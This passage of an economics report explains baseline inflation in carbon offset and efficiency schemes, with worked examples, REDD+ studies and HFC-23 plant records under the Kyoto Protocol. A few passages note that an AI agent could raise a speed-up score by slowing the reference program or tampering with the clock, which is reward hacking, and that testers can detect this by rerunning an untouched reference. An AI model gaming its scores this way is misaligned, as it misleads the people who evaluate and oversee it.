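# Baseline inflation in carbon offset and efficiency-reward schemes

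## How payment against a baseline works

Baseline inflation means raising a benchmark so that a scheme pays for reductions nobody made. It can happen wherever payment depends on using or emitting less than one otherwise would have, because someone must first estimate what that amount would have been. Economists know the problem best from carbon offsets, which pay factories, power companies or landowners to emit less greenhouse gas when no law obliges them to. Electricity companies face it when they pay customers to cut consumption at peak hours. Developers of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) might face it too, if they reward an agent for finishing faster or more cheaply than some reference.

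Offset schemes issue credits, each a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that the seller claims to have kept out of the air. Trading them is meant to make cutting emissions cheaper. Bushnell (2012), in *The Economics of Carbon Offsets*, imagines that cutting one more tonne costs twenty euros in Europe, while preventing a tonne by reducing deforestation in Africa costs two. If a European firm may pay for the African tonne instead of cutting its own, total emissions are the same and the reduction costs eighteen euros less. But if the African reduction isn't real, the European firm emits a tonne that nobody has cut elsewhere.

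### The payment formula

Nearly all of these schemes share one piece of arithmetic:

payment = price × (baseline − actual level), or $P = p\,(B - A)$.

The baseline $B$ is the level of emissions, energy use or cost against which a scheme measures and pays for a reduction. A meter can record the actual level $A$, but $B$ is a stand-in for the counterfactual $C$, the level that would have occurred without the scheme. Aldy and Halem (2024) give the example of a new wind farm. If the developer demonstrates that somebody would otherwise have built a coal-fired power plant, the credits reflect the carbon dioxide that plant would have emitted. If nobody would have built the coal plant, or the developer would have put up the turbines anyway, the credits certify no reduction, even though the turbines and the electricity are the same.

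Writers often treat "baseline" and "counterfactual" as synonyms. West et al. (2025), for instance, define a forest project's baseline as the deforestation expected without the project, and also call it the "counterfactual" scenario. The distinction matters here because a baseline is a number that somebody writes in a document, whereas the counterfactual never happened, so nobody can look it up. Bushnell points out that a regulator can hope to measure a plant's emissions accurately once it has registered for offsets, but can only estimate what they would have been had it sold none. An ordinary emissions cap avoids this difficulty because firms must hand in an allowance for every tonne they emit, which in effect sets the baseline at zero.

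Energy savings also can't be measured directly, because they are an absence of consumption. The Efficiency Valuation Organization's *Generally Accepted M&V Principles* (2018), part of an international protocol for measurement and verification, therefore define savings as the energy used in the baseline period minus the energy used in the reporting period, plus or minus "adjustments" for changes in conditions.

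A hypothetical workshop uses 100,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a year and would continue to do so without an efficiency programme. A programme offers it 0.10 euros for each kWh saved. The owner replaces an old compressor, annual consumption falls to 90,000 kWh, and the programme pays 1,000 euros for the 10,000 kWh saved. The baseline and the counterfactual are both 100,000 kWh, so the payment matches the actual saving.

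When they differ, the payment splits into two parts:

$$p\,(B - A) = p\,(C - A) + p\,(B - C)$$

The amount $p\,(C - A)$ pays for what the owner actually saved. The amount $p\,(B - C)$ pays for the difference between the baseline and what would have happened without the scheme. The programme office knows $B$ and $A$, and therefore the total, but it cannot tell from its own records how the total divides between the two amounts. If $B$ is below $C$, the second amount is negative and the owner is paid less than the value of the real saving. In carbon markets, a scheme is over-crediting when it issues more credits than the real reduction warrants, and under-crediting when it issues fewer.

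### Four ways payment can exceed the saving

The owner can change what the workshop does. Suppose she learns a year ahead that this year's consumption will set the baseline. This year is then the reference period, the period whose records fix $B$. She leaves the heaters and the old compressor running overnight and the meter shows 120,000 kWh. The next year, with the new compressor in and the heaters off, it shows 90,000. She collects 3,000 euros, of which 2,000 pays for a manufactured saving, meaning a paid reduction that exists only because somebody inflated the baseline. Every reading is accurate. Yet the workshop has used 210,000 kWh over the two years, where without the programme it would have used 200,000, so the programme has bought an increase. (Whether the trick earns her anything depends on what the wasted electricity cost and how many years the high baseline lasts.)

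Economists call this moral hazard. Bushnell describes two forms of it among firms and countries that sell offsets. They may invest in high-carbon plant to be paid for dropping it, or put off an improvement that would have lowered emissions anyway. The second is much harder to detect, because a regulator would have to notice an improvement that was not made. Critics made a related charge against refrigerant makers who earned credits for destroying the waste gas HFC-23 under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. In *Jurisdictional Reward Funds for Tropical Forest Conservation and Restoration*, Banerjee, Franks and colleagues (2026) describe a version for whole countries. If a fund pays for low deforestation and adjusts each country's baseline to its past performance, a government that does well this year faces a tougher target next year, and so has reason to hold back. They call this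 the ratchet effect and present it as the flaw their proposed design would remove.

The choice of method can also make a baseline too generous, even if the owner wastes no energy and reports her use accurately. Say the workshop used 112,000 kWh in each of two earlier years, then lost a large customer and used 100,000 last year. If the rules let the owner choose between last year's figure and a three-year average, she will choose the average, which is 108,000, and collect 1,800 euros for a saving worth 1,000.

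Under REDD+, a family of schemes that pay for slowing tropical deforestation, early projects could choose among several approved methodologies. Each predicted future deforestation from past deforestation in a "reference area" selected by experts. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, compared reference areas with project areas for the 17 projects that had published maps of their reference areas. At the start, the reference areas were easier to reach and less forested than the projects, and both features are associated with faster clearing. One project in Peru took its reference area from just outside its boundary, where the mean travel time to healthcare (the study's proxy for remoteness) was 13.8 hours, compared with 25.5 hours inside. During the projects' lifetimes, the reference areas lost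 a median of 0.69% of their forest a year, compared with 0.41% in closely matched control areas, though with only 17 projects the difference was not statistically significant.

Swinfield and colleagues also found that for most projects, the methodology used to calculate credits substantially overestimated avoided deforestation, while other approved methodologies, or the same one with different settings, could have given more credible figures. Developers and certifiers both stood to earn more from more credits. This is good evidence of a motive and an opportunity to inflate baselines, but it doesn't prove that any particular developer deliberately chose a method that gave a high number. A developer who sets up a project in remote forest and compares it with neighbouring land will get an inflated baseline even without intending to.

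Sometimes the rule-makers themselves choose the generous method. CarbonPlan, a non-profit that analyses climate programmes, describes how this can happen with credits for managing timberland. The baseline there is the carbon that would remain in the trees under typical harvesting, so a lower baseline earns more credits. Landowners may not claim a baseline below "common practice", the average carbon stock of supposedly similar forests in the region. If that average includes dissimilar forests and is too low for a given tract, the owner can claim a low baseline and collect credits for carbon that was never at risk.

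Average baselines lead to adverse selection, in which participants whose baseline is already too generous tend to be the ones who join. Suppose a programme gives two workshops of the same size a baseline of 100,000 kWh, which is the average of what they would use without it. One would use 80,000 kWh and the other 120,000. The first signs up, changes nothing and collects 2,000 euros. The second would have to cut 20,000 kWh before earning anything, so it stays out. The programme records a saving of 20,000 kWh, although total consumption has not changed. If the saving were issued as credits and a buyer used them to justify higher emissions, total emissions would rise.

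Van Benthem and Kerr (2010), in *Optimizing Voluntary Deforestation Policy*, attribute the problem to the combination of voluntary entry and participants knowing more about their own baselines than the regulator does. If either condition were absent, the two workshops would no longer sort themselves. This sorting also explains why honest mistakes in baselines don't cancel out. A baseline set too high attracts a participant and costs the scheme money, but one set too low keeps the participant out, so it saves nothing to offset that cost.

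Bushnell notes that if the regulator overestimates every firm's emissions, and not just some firms', sellers are still paid for cuts they didn't make, but the firms that sold nothing also emit less than forecast. Total emissions can then be lower than planners expected, even though the offsets raised them above what they would otherwise have been. He thinks offsets can be useful in this case because heavy sales show that the forecast was too high, though this depends on the caps elsewhere being adjusted in response.

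Selection can also depend on things other than the baseline, such as how fast a firm is growing. Chen, Ryan and Xu, in *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets*, studied Chinese firms that sold offsets under the Clean Development Mechanism, the Kyoto scheme that let projects in developing countries earn credits and sell them to richer countries. The firms' emissions rose by 49% after they started a project. In the economists' model, 35 percentage points of that rise came from faster-growing firms choosing to join, and 14 came from the projects making firms grow. Anyone comparing the firms' emissions before and after would have attributed the whole rise to the scheme.

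The most direct way to collect too much is to falsify the measurement. The owner could report 120,000 kWh for a reference year in which she used 100,000. She would collect the same 3,000 euros as if she had run the heaters all night, without paying for the electricity. Making this year's meter read low would have the same result.

Outsiders often have trouble checking such records. In February 2026, a cookstove project in Myanmar issued the first credits under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement, the new UN-supervised carbon market. According to Down To Earth's *First UN carbon credits under Paris Agreement face scrutiny* (2026), auditors could not visit the sites because of the security risk, so they relied on remote interviews. Campaign groups allege that the project may have significantly overstated its benefits, and they question its monitoring and its assumptions about how much people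 used the stoves. Little would have prevented someone from falsifying a figure, though none of this shows that anyone did.

### What counts as baseline inflation

Baseline inflation means raising the baseline above the counterfactual through changed conduct, choice of method or altered measurements. The owner who ran her heaters all night inflated her baseline, as did the owner who picked the three-year average because it was higher and the one who misreported the reference year. The frugal workshop was over-credited without inflation, because it only accepted a baseline that was already generous. Tampering with this year's meter is fraud but not baseline inflation, because it lowers $A$ and leaves $B$ unchanged.

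Plain error occurs when a baseline misses the counterfactual but nobody moved it for gain. A cold winter in the reference year can cause it, as can a drop in a factory's orders that has nothing to do with the scheme. The Efficiency Valuation Organization's *Measuring and Verifying Energy Savings* warns that a direct comparison of energy use before and after a project reflects many variables unrelated to the project. Error can make a baseline too high or too low. Swinfield and colleagues found three forest projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, that had avoided more deforestation than they claimed. If a rule-maker's regional average is wrong, that is plain error unless somebody set it to hand out more credits, in which case it is inflation.

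The distinction therefore depends on whether the prospect of payment caused the higher baseline, which is also a counterfactual question. To tell whether the workshop inflated its consumption, one needs to know what it would have consumed if the owner had never heard of the programme. Meter readings are little help, because they look much the same in a busy year as in a wasteful one.

### The schemes and the evidence

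The cases in this report come from three kinds of scheme. Offset credits pay a plant, project or country for emitting less than its baseline. Electricity rebates pay customers for using less than usual at certain hours. The utility or grid operator commonly estimates usual consumption from the customers' own recent records. Efficiency bonuses and speed-up scores for AI agents reward using less time, money, energy or computation than a baseline. A speed-up score is the reference running time divided by the new running time, so an agent can raise it either by writing a faster program or by slowing down the reference. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises a measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

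A theoretical model can show whether inflating the baseline would be profitable for a self-interested participant under stated rules, but not whether anyone did it. Plant records are better evidence of that because they show output and waste month by month, and a jump that coincides with the start of a reference period is hard to attribute to chance. They seldom show why a manager ordered the increase.

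Independent studies estimate the whole gap between paid and real savings by comparing participants with similar non-participants. Swinfield and colleagues concede that these estimates are difficult to verify because the counterfactual cannot be observed. But they note that the methods perform reliably on simulated landscapes where the true rate of deforestation is known, and that a hidden difference between projects and controls would have to be several times as strong as the strongest measured one to overturn the finding of over-crediting. They say that dividing the gap among its causes is much less certain.

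Electricity markets offer two further sources of evidence. Researchers can run field experiments that assign a payment rule to customers at random, and the customers without the rule show roughly what the others would have done without it. Enforcement cases can reveal intent through internal messages or admissions, but only for the companies that regulators caught.

Testers of AI agents can keep an untouched copy of the reference program and run it again, so they can nearly observe the counterfactual, which no climate regulator can do. An agent that slows the reference or tampers with the clock leaves a discrepancy that anyone can reproduce. Such a test is direct evidence about one agent under one scoring rule, whereas a refrigerant plant's records are evidence about AI agents only by analogy.

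## Theory: which payment rules make inflation profitable

A government can charge a factory for each tonne it emits or pay it for each tonne it cuts. In their survey *Environmental Economics*, Cropper and Oates (1992) give the example of sulphur emissions, where a subsidy of ten cents for each pound a firm cuts creates the same incentive as a tax of ten cents on each pound it emits. Either way, emitting one more pound leaves the firm ten cents poorer.

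In the notation above, a charge costs the firm $pA$. A subsidy pays it $p(B - A)$, or $pB - pA$. The only difference is the lump sum $pB$, so an established firm that cannot influence $B$ will choose the same level of emissions under either policy.

"Asymmetry between Bribes and Charges", a 1966 paper by Morton Kamien, Nancy Schwartz and Trenery Dolbear, disputes the equivalence between charging for pollution and paying firms to reduce it. To levy a charge, the government only needs to measure the firm's current emissions. To pay for a reduction, it also needs a starting level, and the obvious choice is the firm's own past emissions. A firm that expects the subsidy can therefore emit more beforehand, and each extra unit raises the starting level and every later payment. Under a charge, an extra unit in any year only adds to the bill. A subsidy therefore discourages pollution once it starts,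 but can encourage it beforehand.

Environmental subsidies that pay for equipment avoid this weakness because they need no baseline. Syracuse University lecture notes on pollution taxes distinguish a payment for adopting a specific clean technology, such as a solar panel, from a payment per unit cut below a predetermined level, and describe most environmental subsidies as the first kind. The drawback of paying for equipment is that the owner collects the same amount whether it cuts emissions a lot or a little.

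### The profit condition

Suppose that one reference year sets the baseline and that the scheme then pays for $T$ crediting years. The owner uses $D$ units more than she needs in the reference year. Each wasted unit costs her $c$, and each unit of recorded saving earns the price $p$. Her baseline is $D$ units higher in every crediting year, so she gains $pDT$ and has spent $cD$. Inflation pays when

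$$p\,D\,T > c\,D, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p\,T > c.$$

The owner bears the cost once but collects the gain every year, so the number of crediting years matters a lot. The condition also does not depend on $D$, so if one wasted unit is profitable, the next one is too. The owner should keep wasting units until she runs out of capacity, reaches a limit in the rules, finds that extra units have become more expensive, or begins to worry about getting caught.

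Suppose a plant's true use is 100 units a year, the credit price is 10 per unit, and there are seven crediting years. The owner raises use to 130 in the reference year and then returns to 100. The scheme pays her for 30 units a year, a total of 2,100. If each wasted unit costs her 4, she spends 120 and makes a profit of 1,980. She would break even only if a wasted unit cost 70, seven times the credit price. The scheme records 210 units saved, although the plant has used 30 more than it would have without the scheme.

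Later payments are worth less than immediate ones. At an interest rate of 10%, the seven payments are worth about 1,460 in the reference year, and the break-even cost falls from 70 to about 49.

The risk of detection matters more, and its effect depends on the penalty. Suppose the owner also makes a real cut of 10 units a year, which would earn her 700 honestly, and collects 2,800 with the inflated baseline. If an auditor who catches her only resets the baseline to 100, she loses the extra 2,100 and the 120 she spent, but keeps the 700. Inflating then pays unless the chance of getting caught exceeds about 94%. If the auditor cancels all her credits, the threshold falls to about 71%. Under the same penalty, the threshold is about 24% for an owner with a real cut of 90 units a year, who has 6,300 of honest income to lose. By this calculation, participants with the least real saving to sell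 are the hardest to deter.

Some owners must build or buy something before they have anything to reduce. A comment published with Bushnell's paper on offsets gives an example in which firms choose between a clean technique, which uses one unit of emissions and five of another input, and a dirty one, which uses five units of emissions and one of the other input. Switching techniques costs money. The comment uses the example to discuss adverse selection, but with some prices added, it also illustrates baseline inflation.

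Let emissions cost 4 a unit and the other input 3. The clean technique then costs 19 a year to run and the dirty one 23, so a new firm would choose clean. Suppose a scheme pays 10 per unit of emissions reduced, for seven years, to firms that convert from dirty to clean, and conversion costs 100. A firm that starts dirty spends an extra 4 in the reference year and 100 to convert. It then cuts emissions by 4 units a year and collects $4 \times 10 \times 7 = 280$ for adopting the technique it would otherwise have chosen at the start. If the credit price were 3, it would collect only 84, less than the 104 it spent. A large conversion cost therefore protects a scheme only when the credit price is low.

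### Highest, average or lowest year

Most scheme designers would be reluctant to set a baseline from a single year. Suppose the reference period is three years, true use is 100 in each, and the price and crediting years are as before. The rule for combining the three years then determines how much the owner is paid for her waste.

| Baseline rule | One year pushed to 130: baseline | Extra payment over seven years | All three years pushed to 130: extra payment | Inflation pays if a wasted unit costs less than |
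|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest year | 130 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 70 |
| Average | 110 | 700 | 2,100 | 23.3 |
| Lowest year | 100 | 0 | 2,100 | 23.3 |

Under the highest-year rule, a longer reference period gives no protection, because the owner can inflate one year and run the other two normally. Averaging over $n$ years changes the condition for profitable inflation from $pT > c$ to $pT > nc$. Here, each wasted unit earns a third as much, but inflation can still be profitable. If a wasted unit still costs 4, the owner will inflate all three years, waste 90 units instead of 30, and make 1,740. Averaging can therefore triple the waste if it fails to stop the inflation.

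The average and lowest-year rules have the same break-even cost, but they give very different results when the owner learns of the scheme late. If two of the three years are already over, she can still raise the last one to 130 and collect 700 under the average rule. Under the lowest-year rule she gets nothing, because one year she could not influence is enough to keep the baseline at 100. This is a strong argument for the lowest-year rule, provided the reference period starts before anyone knew of the scheme.

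The lowest-year rule has a drawback when use varies for ordinary reasons. Suppose use was 90, 100 and 110 over three years. The highest-year rule sets the baseline at 110 and pays an owner who would normally use 100 units 700 for changing nothing. The lowest-year rule sets it at 90, so the same owner can cut 10 units a year and earn nothing. She may then refuse to join. Or, if she can tell that the low year will set her baseline, she may waste 10 units that year to raise the baseline from 90 to 100, and later collect 700 for cutting 10 units. This only restores the baseline to the counterfactual, so it isn't baseline inflation as defined here, but it still wastes 10 units.

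A baseline can also roll forward, so that each year's use becomes the next year's baseline. Over seven years, the payments $p(x_0 - x_1)$, $p(x_1 - x_2)$ and so on then add up to only $p(x_0 - x_7)$, because the intermediate terms cancel. The owner who raised her use to 130 in the reference year collects 300 once instead of 300 a year. But a real, lasting cut of 10 units also earns 100 once instead of 700 over seven years. The terms cancel only if the owner has to pay when her use rises. If the scheme pays for falls and never charges for rises, she can alternate between 130 and 100 and collect 300 every second year for 30 wasted units that cost her 120.

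### Baselines tied to output

With a fixed baseline, the owner has an incentive to waste only during the reference period. In a crediting year, each wasted unit raises $A$ and lowers the owner's payment by 10. Many industrial schemes can't use a fixed baseline, because a factory that lost half its customers would earn credits for the drop in production. They set the baseline at $B = rQ$ instead, where $r$ is the waste per unit of product in the reference period and $Q$ is this year's production.

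A factory makes 100 units of product a year and one unit of waste with each. In the reference year its owner lets the process run badly, which raises the ratio to 1.3. Once crediting starts, she destroys all the waste at negligible cost, so $A$ is zero, and she collects 13 per unit of product, 3 of it from the inflated ratio. At the reference output of 100 units, the manufactured saving is 30 units of waste a year, the same as under a fixed baseline of 130. If output doubles, the manufactured saving rises to 60.

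She also now has a reason to produce more. Suppose one more unit of product costs 28 to make and sells for 20. Without the scheme, nobody would make it. With the scheme, she loses 8 on the unit but earns 13 in credits, so she makes it. Neither the product nor its waste would otherwise exist, so none of the 13 pays for a real reduction. Even at the honest ratio of 1, the extra unit earns 10 in credits against a loss of 8 and is still worth making. The incentive disappears only if the credits on a unit are worth less than the loss on making it, or if the rules cap the output that earns credits.

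Some schemes use the reference ratio only as a ceiling and pay for the waste that a plant actually produces and destroys, as the Kyoto scheme for HFC-23 did. The payment is $p$ times the smaller of $W$ and $rQ$, where $W$ is the waste produced this year. An owner whose process naturally yields 100 units of waste under a ceiling of 130 can earn 10 for each extra unit she produces each year, up to the ceiling. She needs a high ratio in the reference period to get that ceiling, and must keep running the process badly afterwards to reach it.

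### Baselines for newcomers

The lump sum $pB$ also affects which firms operate. Cropper and Oates explain that a subsidy attracts firms to a polluting industry by raising profits, while a tax drives some away by lowering them. A firm that pays only for its last unit of damage, not for the total, can look profitable even when society would be better off without it.

Kohn, in *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions*, explains how a subsidy for cutting emissions can raise pollution in the simplest case, where every unit of product causes the same emissions and firms can cut them only by producing less. Firms start with no excess profit. When the subsidy is introduced, each firm reduces its output to collect it and earns a profit. New firms then enter until that profit is gone. By then the price of the product must be lower than before, since at a higher price some firms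 would refuse the subsidy, expand, and make money. Customers buy more at the lower price, so total output and emissions rise, although each firm emits less.

The result depends on its assumptions. Stuart Mestelman, whose simulations Kohn reviews, found that total emissions can fall if firms emit less per unit as they shrink, or if new firms bid up the cost of scarce managers. Kohn adds that emissions can also fall if firms use equipment that removes pollution.

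This argument works only if new firms also get a baseline. A firm that would not have existed without the subsidy would otherwise have emitted nothing, so a baseline above zero would mean paying it for reductions nobody made. Cropper and Oates describe a remedy that Gene Mumy proposed in 1980. Firms pay a tax on emissions above a baseline and collect a subsidy for going below it, but new firms have a baseline of zero. Existing firms keep their right to the subsidy if they close, and may sell it, so they have no reason to stay open just to collect it. The remedy deals with entry and exit, but it wouldn't stop an existing firm from raising its own baseline before the scheme took effect.

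### What participants know and the regulator doesn't

Participants in the examples so far raise their baselines deliberately. Most formal work on offsets is instead about what happens when the regulator sets baselines and participants decide whether to accept them.

Fischer (2004), in *Project-Based Mechanisms for Emissions Reductions*, compares historical emissions, an industry average and expected emissions as possible rules for setting baselines. She argues that the conditions for adverse selection are present because participation is voluntary and sellers probably know more than the certifier, and that some investments would pay for themselves without credits. She concludes that baseline rules may be systematically biased towards giving out too many credits and may distort investment.

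A small example shows why choosing among these is hard. Two factories have each emitted 100 tonnes a year. One has already decided to replace its boiler, which will cut its emissions to 70 tonnes. The other will stay at 100 unless someone pays it to cut 20 tonnes, which would cost it 150. The credit price is 10 a tonne, and the industry average is 90 tonnes. The certifier can't tell the factories apart and thinks each has an even chance of replacing its boiler, so it expects each to emit 85 tonnes.

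If the baseline is historical emissions, the second factory is paid 200 for its 20 tonnes and goes ahead with its project, while the first is paid 300 without making a real cut. If the baseline is the industry average, the first is paid 200, and the second declines because it would earn only 100 for a project that costs 150. If the baseline is expected emissions, which are correct on average across the two factories, the first is still paid 150 without making a real cut, and the second still declines. In this example, both rules that reduce the overpayment also prevent the only real cut.

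In its Third Assessment Report (2001), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change described setting a baseline as a trade-off between the cost of certifying projects and the environmental harm from problems such as adverse selection and moral hazard. It also observed that issuing credits for only a fraction of the estimated reductions makes investors less interested in financing projects.

Some economists hoped that crediting whole sectors of a country's economy instead of single projects would help. A country would earn credits if a sector's emissions fell below an agreed baseline. *The Trouble With Voluntary Emissions Trading* (Millard-Ball, 2013) examines this idea. *Adverse Selection in an Opt-in Emissions Trading Program* studies the same kind of scheme for transport and attributes the difficulty to the large uncertainty in regulators' predictions.

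Tightening the baseline does not reliably improve the credits. In the notation used here, the share of credits that represent no real reduction is

$$\frac{\sum_i \max(B_i - C_i,\,0)}{\sum_i \max(B_i - A_i,\,0)}$$

where $i$ runs over countries. Millard-Ball shows in an appendix that a more generous baseline may raise or lower this share. Imagine three countries with counterfactual emissions of 90, 110 and 110. Each can cut 10 units at a cost of 4 a unit, the credit price is 10, and the regulator gives all three the same baseline.

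| Baseline | Credits issued | Credits for no real cut | Share | Real cuts | Credits minus real cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 15 | 5 | 33% | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 105 | 35 | 15 | 43% | 30 | 5 |
| 110 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 30 | 20 |
| 115 | 65 | 35 | 54% | 30 | 35 |

At baselines of 95 and 100, only the low-emitting country joins. At 105 the other two also find it worthwhile, and the share of bad credits falls because each of them collects 5 credits for 10 units of real cuts. But this share is a poor guide to the harm. It is lower at 110 than at 100, yet if buyers use every credit to emit more, total emissions rise by 20 units at 110 and by 10 at 100. The best baseline in this table is 105, but a regulator would have to know all three countries' counterfactual emissions to find it, and could then give each country its own baseline.

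Van Benthem and Kerr (2013), in *Scale and Transfers in International Emissions Offset Programs*, compare voluntary offsets with a pure subsidy. The subsidy is efficient because it brings everyone in, but it requires very large payments. In the row for 115, which is roughly this case, all three countries join and the buyers pay for 65 credits to get 30 units of real cuts. They then examine three ways to improve an offset scheme: setting baselines over a larger area, discounting the credits and making baselines stricter.

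In the three-country example, a stricter baseline of 95 drives out the two high emitters and loses 20 units of real cuts. Discounting credits by half at a baseline of 105 has the same effect, because those two countries would each earn 25 for a cut that costs 40. A single baseline for the whole group does much better. At 100 per country, the group baseline is 300 against a counterfactual of 310. If the group joins and cuts 30 units, it gets 20 credits worth 200 for cuts that cost 120. When the countries were credited separately at the same baseline, they also received 20 credits but made only 10 units of real cuts. The gain comes from pooling countries whose baselines are too high with countries whose baselines are too low. It would disappear if the regulator had erred in the same direction for all of them, and it requires the members to agree on how to share the money.

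Bushnell's *Adverse Selection and Emissions Offsets* (2011) refers to continuing evidence that projects earn money for things their owners would have done anyway. Adverse selection alone could explain this, so the evidence doesn't show that participants inflated their baselines.

### Incentive and conduct

Plott and Mestelman (1968), in *A Note on the Symmetry between Bribes and Charges*, replied to the early critics with a model of polluters who act over time on incomplete information. The bribe gave the best result in this model and the tax did not, but they concluded that neither policy could be called superior in such a setting, because every such result depends on the particular features of the model.

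The profit condition is less fragile because it only compares a cost with a gain, but it doesn't show how often people inflate baselines when doing so is profitable. It assumes that the owner knows the rules before the reference period ends, can waste energy or make extra waste at will, expects the scheme to last and the price to hold, and is willing to inflate the baseline. It also assumes that the factory has a single decision-maker. A plant manager whose bonus depends on this year's costs may refuse to waste anything for credits that will arrive after he has changed jobs.

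If an owner inflates her baseline for money, waste should rise during the reference period, but not before she knows about that period. Under a fixed baseline, the extra waste should stop when crediting begins. Under an output-linked rule with a ceiling, it should continue, with total waste reaching the ceiling but going little beyond it, and fall in any period when the plant can't earn credits. A factory's monthly records of production and waste can show whether waste followed these patterns.

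## Plant records: HFC-23 credits under the Kyoto Protocol

Refrigerant makers produce HCFC-22 by reacting chloroform with hydrogen fluoride, which replaces chlorine atoms with fluorine. Replacing two of chloroform's three chlorine atoms produces HCFC-22, which is used in air conditioners and refrigerators and as a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. Replacing all three produces HFC-23. Factories can sell some of the HFC-23, but where no law forbids it they typically release the rest into the air.

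Operators partly control the waste ratio, the tonnes of HFC-23 formed per tonne of HCFC-22. The ratio depends on how hard the plant runs, the type and age of the catalyst, and other operating conditions, according to the July 2010 *Note on AM0001* by the Methodologies Panel, a group of technical advisers to the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). The note gives a range of 1.4% to 4%. DuPont reported 1.37% at its Louisville plant and regarded this as economically attractive, because making less waste yields more product from the same chemicals.

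The Kyoto Protocol converted other greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide equivalents using their global warming potential, the heat a tonne of the gas traps over a century relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. HFC-23, which stays in the atmosphere for about 250 years, had a potential of 11,700, so a plant could earn 11,700 credits for each tonne it destroyed.

The plant destroys HFC-23 by burning it with air, steam and fuel at more than 1,200°C, then washes out the acids and neutralises them with lime. Schneider, Graichen and Stricker (2004), in *Submission to the CDM Executive Board on HFC-23 CDM projects*, put the cost of destruction at $0.30 to $0.80 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, including the equipment. Credits then sold for roughly $3 to $10 each.

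By mid-2010 these projects had received 52% of all credits issued under the CDM. CDM Watch (2011), a campaign group now called Carbon Market Watch, counted 288 million credits from 19 projects by May 2011.

### The crediting rule

The CDM's Executive Board, the UN body that ran the scheme, credited HFC-23 destruction under a methodology called AM0001, which originated in a 2003 proposal for a plant in Ulsan, South Korea. An early revision, the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Draft Approved baseline methodology AM0001*, limited the HFC-23 a plant could be credited for to each year's HCFC-22 output times a past ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22. That ratio was the lowest from the three years before destruction began, capped at 4%. The draft did not limit HCFC-22 output, and it allowed new plants to join.

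Schneider and his two colleagues warned in October 2004 that this would reward production for its own sake. They calculated that at a 4% ratio and a credit price of about $4, an investor could profitably build an HCFC-22 plant just to destroy its waste gas, without selling any HCFC-22.

From version 3 onwards, AM0001 limited both the ratio and the output. The draft of version 5, the CDM Executive Board's *Revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001*, sets out the calculation:

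$$\text{credits} = 11{,}700 \times \min\{H,\; w \times \min(Q,\,Q_{\max})\}$$

Here $H$ is the HFC-23 destroyed this year, $Q$ is this year's HCFC-22 output, $Q_{\max}$ is the highest annual output in the reference period, and $w$ is the cut-off ratio, the lowest annual waste ratio in the same period or 3%, whichever is lower. The reference period was the plant's last three years of operation up to the end of 2004. A plant without adequate records had to use 1.5%. (The full formula also subtracts the emissions from destruction, which are generally below 1% of the total.)

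Suppose a plant made 8,000, 9,000 and 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in its three reference years, with HFC-23 waste ratios of 3.3%, 2.9% and 3.1%. It could earn credits on at most 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year at a waste ratio of at most 2.9%, which gives 290 tonnes of HFC-23, or 3.39 million credits.

The Board assumed that a plant would otherwise have released all its waste HFC-23, so an operator could inflate the baseline during the crediting years by generating extra waste, up to the ceiling.

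The lowest-year rule protected the waste ratio from earlier manipulation, since 2002 was over before anyone proposed AM0001, but under the highest-year rule plants could still inflate their output limit in 2003 and 2004. Some factories, called swing plants, could make either HCFC-22 or the older CFC refrigerants, and the Board let them count past CFC output towards the limit as an HCFC-22 equivalent. They could therefore raise their HCFC-22 output well beyond past levels and still earn credits on all of it.

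### What one tonne of HCFC-22 earned

At a 3% ratio, each tonne of HCFC-22 comes with 0.03 tonnes of HFC-23, worth 351 credits. At 1.1%, the lowest ratio any CDM plant reported for a period without credits, each tonne earns about 129. The table shows the income at two credit prices.

| Waste ratio | Credits per tonne of HCFC-22 | Income at $5 a credit | Income at $10 a credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (the ceiling) | 351 | $1,755 | $3,510 |
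| 2.75% (average cut-off of the 19 projects) | 322 | $1,609 | $3,218 |
| 1.64% (lowest cut-off) | 192 | $959 | $1,919 |
| 1.1% | 129 | $644 | $1,287 |

HCFC-22 sold for about $1,500 to $2,000 a tonne in 2004. Once credits reached $5 or $6, a plant at the 3% ceiling could therefore earn more from HFC-23 credits than from selling HCFC-22. At 1.1%, it would have earned almost two-thirds less from credits.

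By 2010, both prices had changed. *Ethically Bankrupt*, published by Carbon Market Watch and written by the Environmental Investigation Agency, another campaign group, compared them for a plant with a 2.88% cut-off. At €8 a credit, the credits on one tonne of HCFC-22 were worth about €2,695, while the HCFC-22 sold in China for a record €1,626. After China took 65% of the credit income in tax, the plant kept about €943, compared with €600 from the sale after paying for raw materials. The agency also reported that credits brought the Indian manufacturer SRF about two-thirds of its fluorochemical revenue in 2009.

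Making extra HFC-23 used chloroform and hydrogen fluoride that could have become HCFC-22. By molecular weight, each tonne of HFC-23 displaced about 1.24 tonnes of HCFC-22, worth about €2,000 even at the record price. Each tonne also used more hydrogen fluoride than the HCFC-22 it displaced and cost a few thousand euros to destroy. But at €8 a credit, it earned €93,600, or €32,800 after Chinese tax. Making extra waste was therefore profitable by a wide margin, as long as the plant was below its ceiling.

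### Waste ratios at the cut-off

In 2010, CDM Watch formally asked the Board's advisers to revise AM0001. Its request, Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues*, examined 19 registered projects using their design documents and 163 monitoring reports, which plants had to file to get credits. Seventeen of the projects had received credits by February 2010.

At 11 of the 17 plants, the waste ratio stayed almost constant at or just above the cut-off, though it had varied much more at most plants during the reference period. At three others it moved above and below the cut-off, as one would expect if nobody were managing it to earn credits. At another plant, project 449, the ratio was below the cut-off in the first monitoring report and above it in every later one. CDM Watch asked whether the operators had realised only after the first report how much money they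 were losing.

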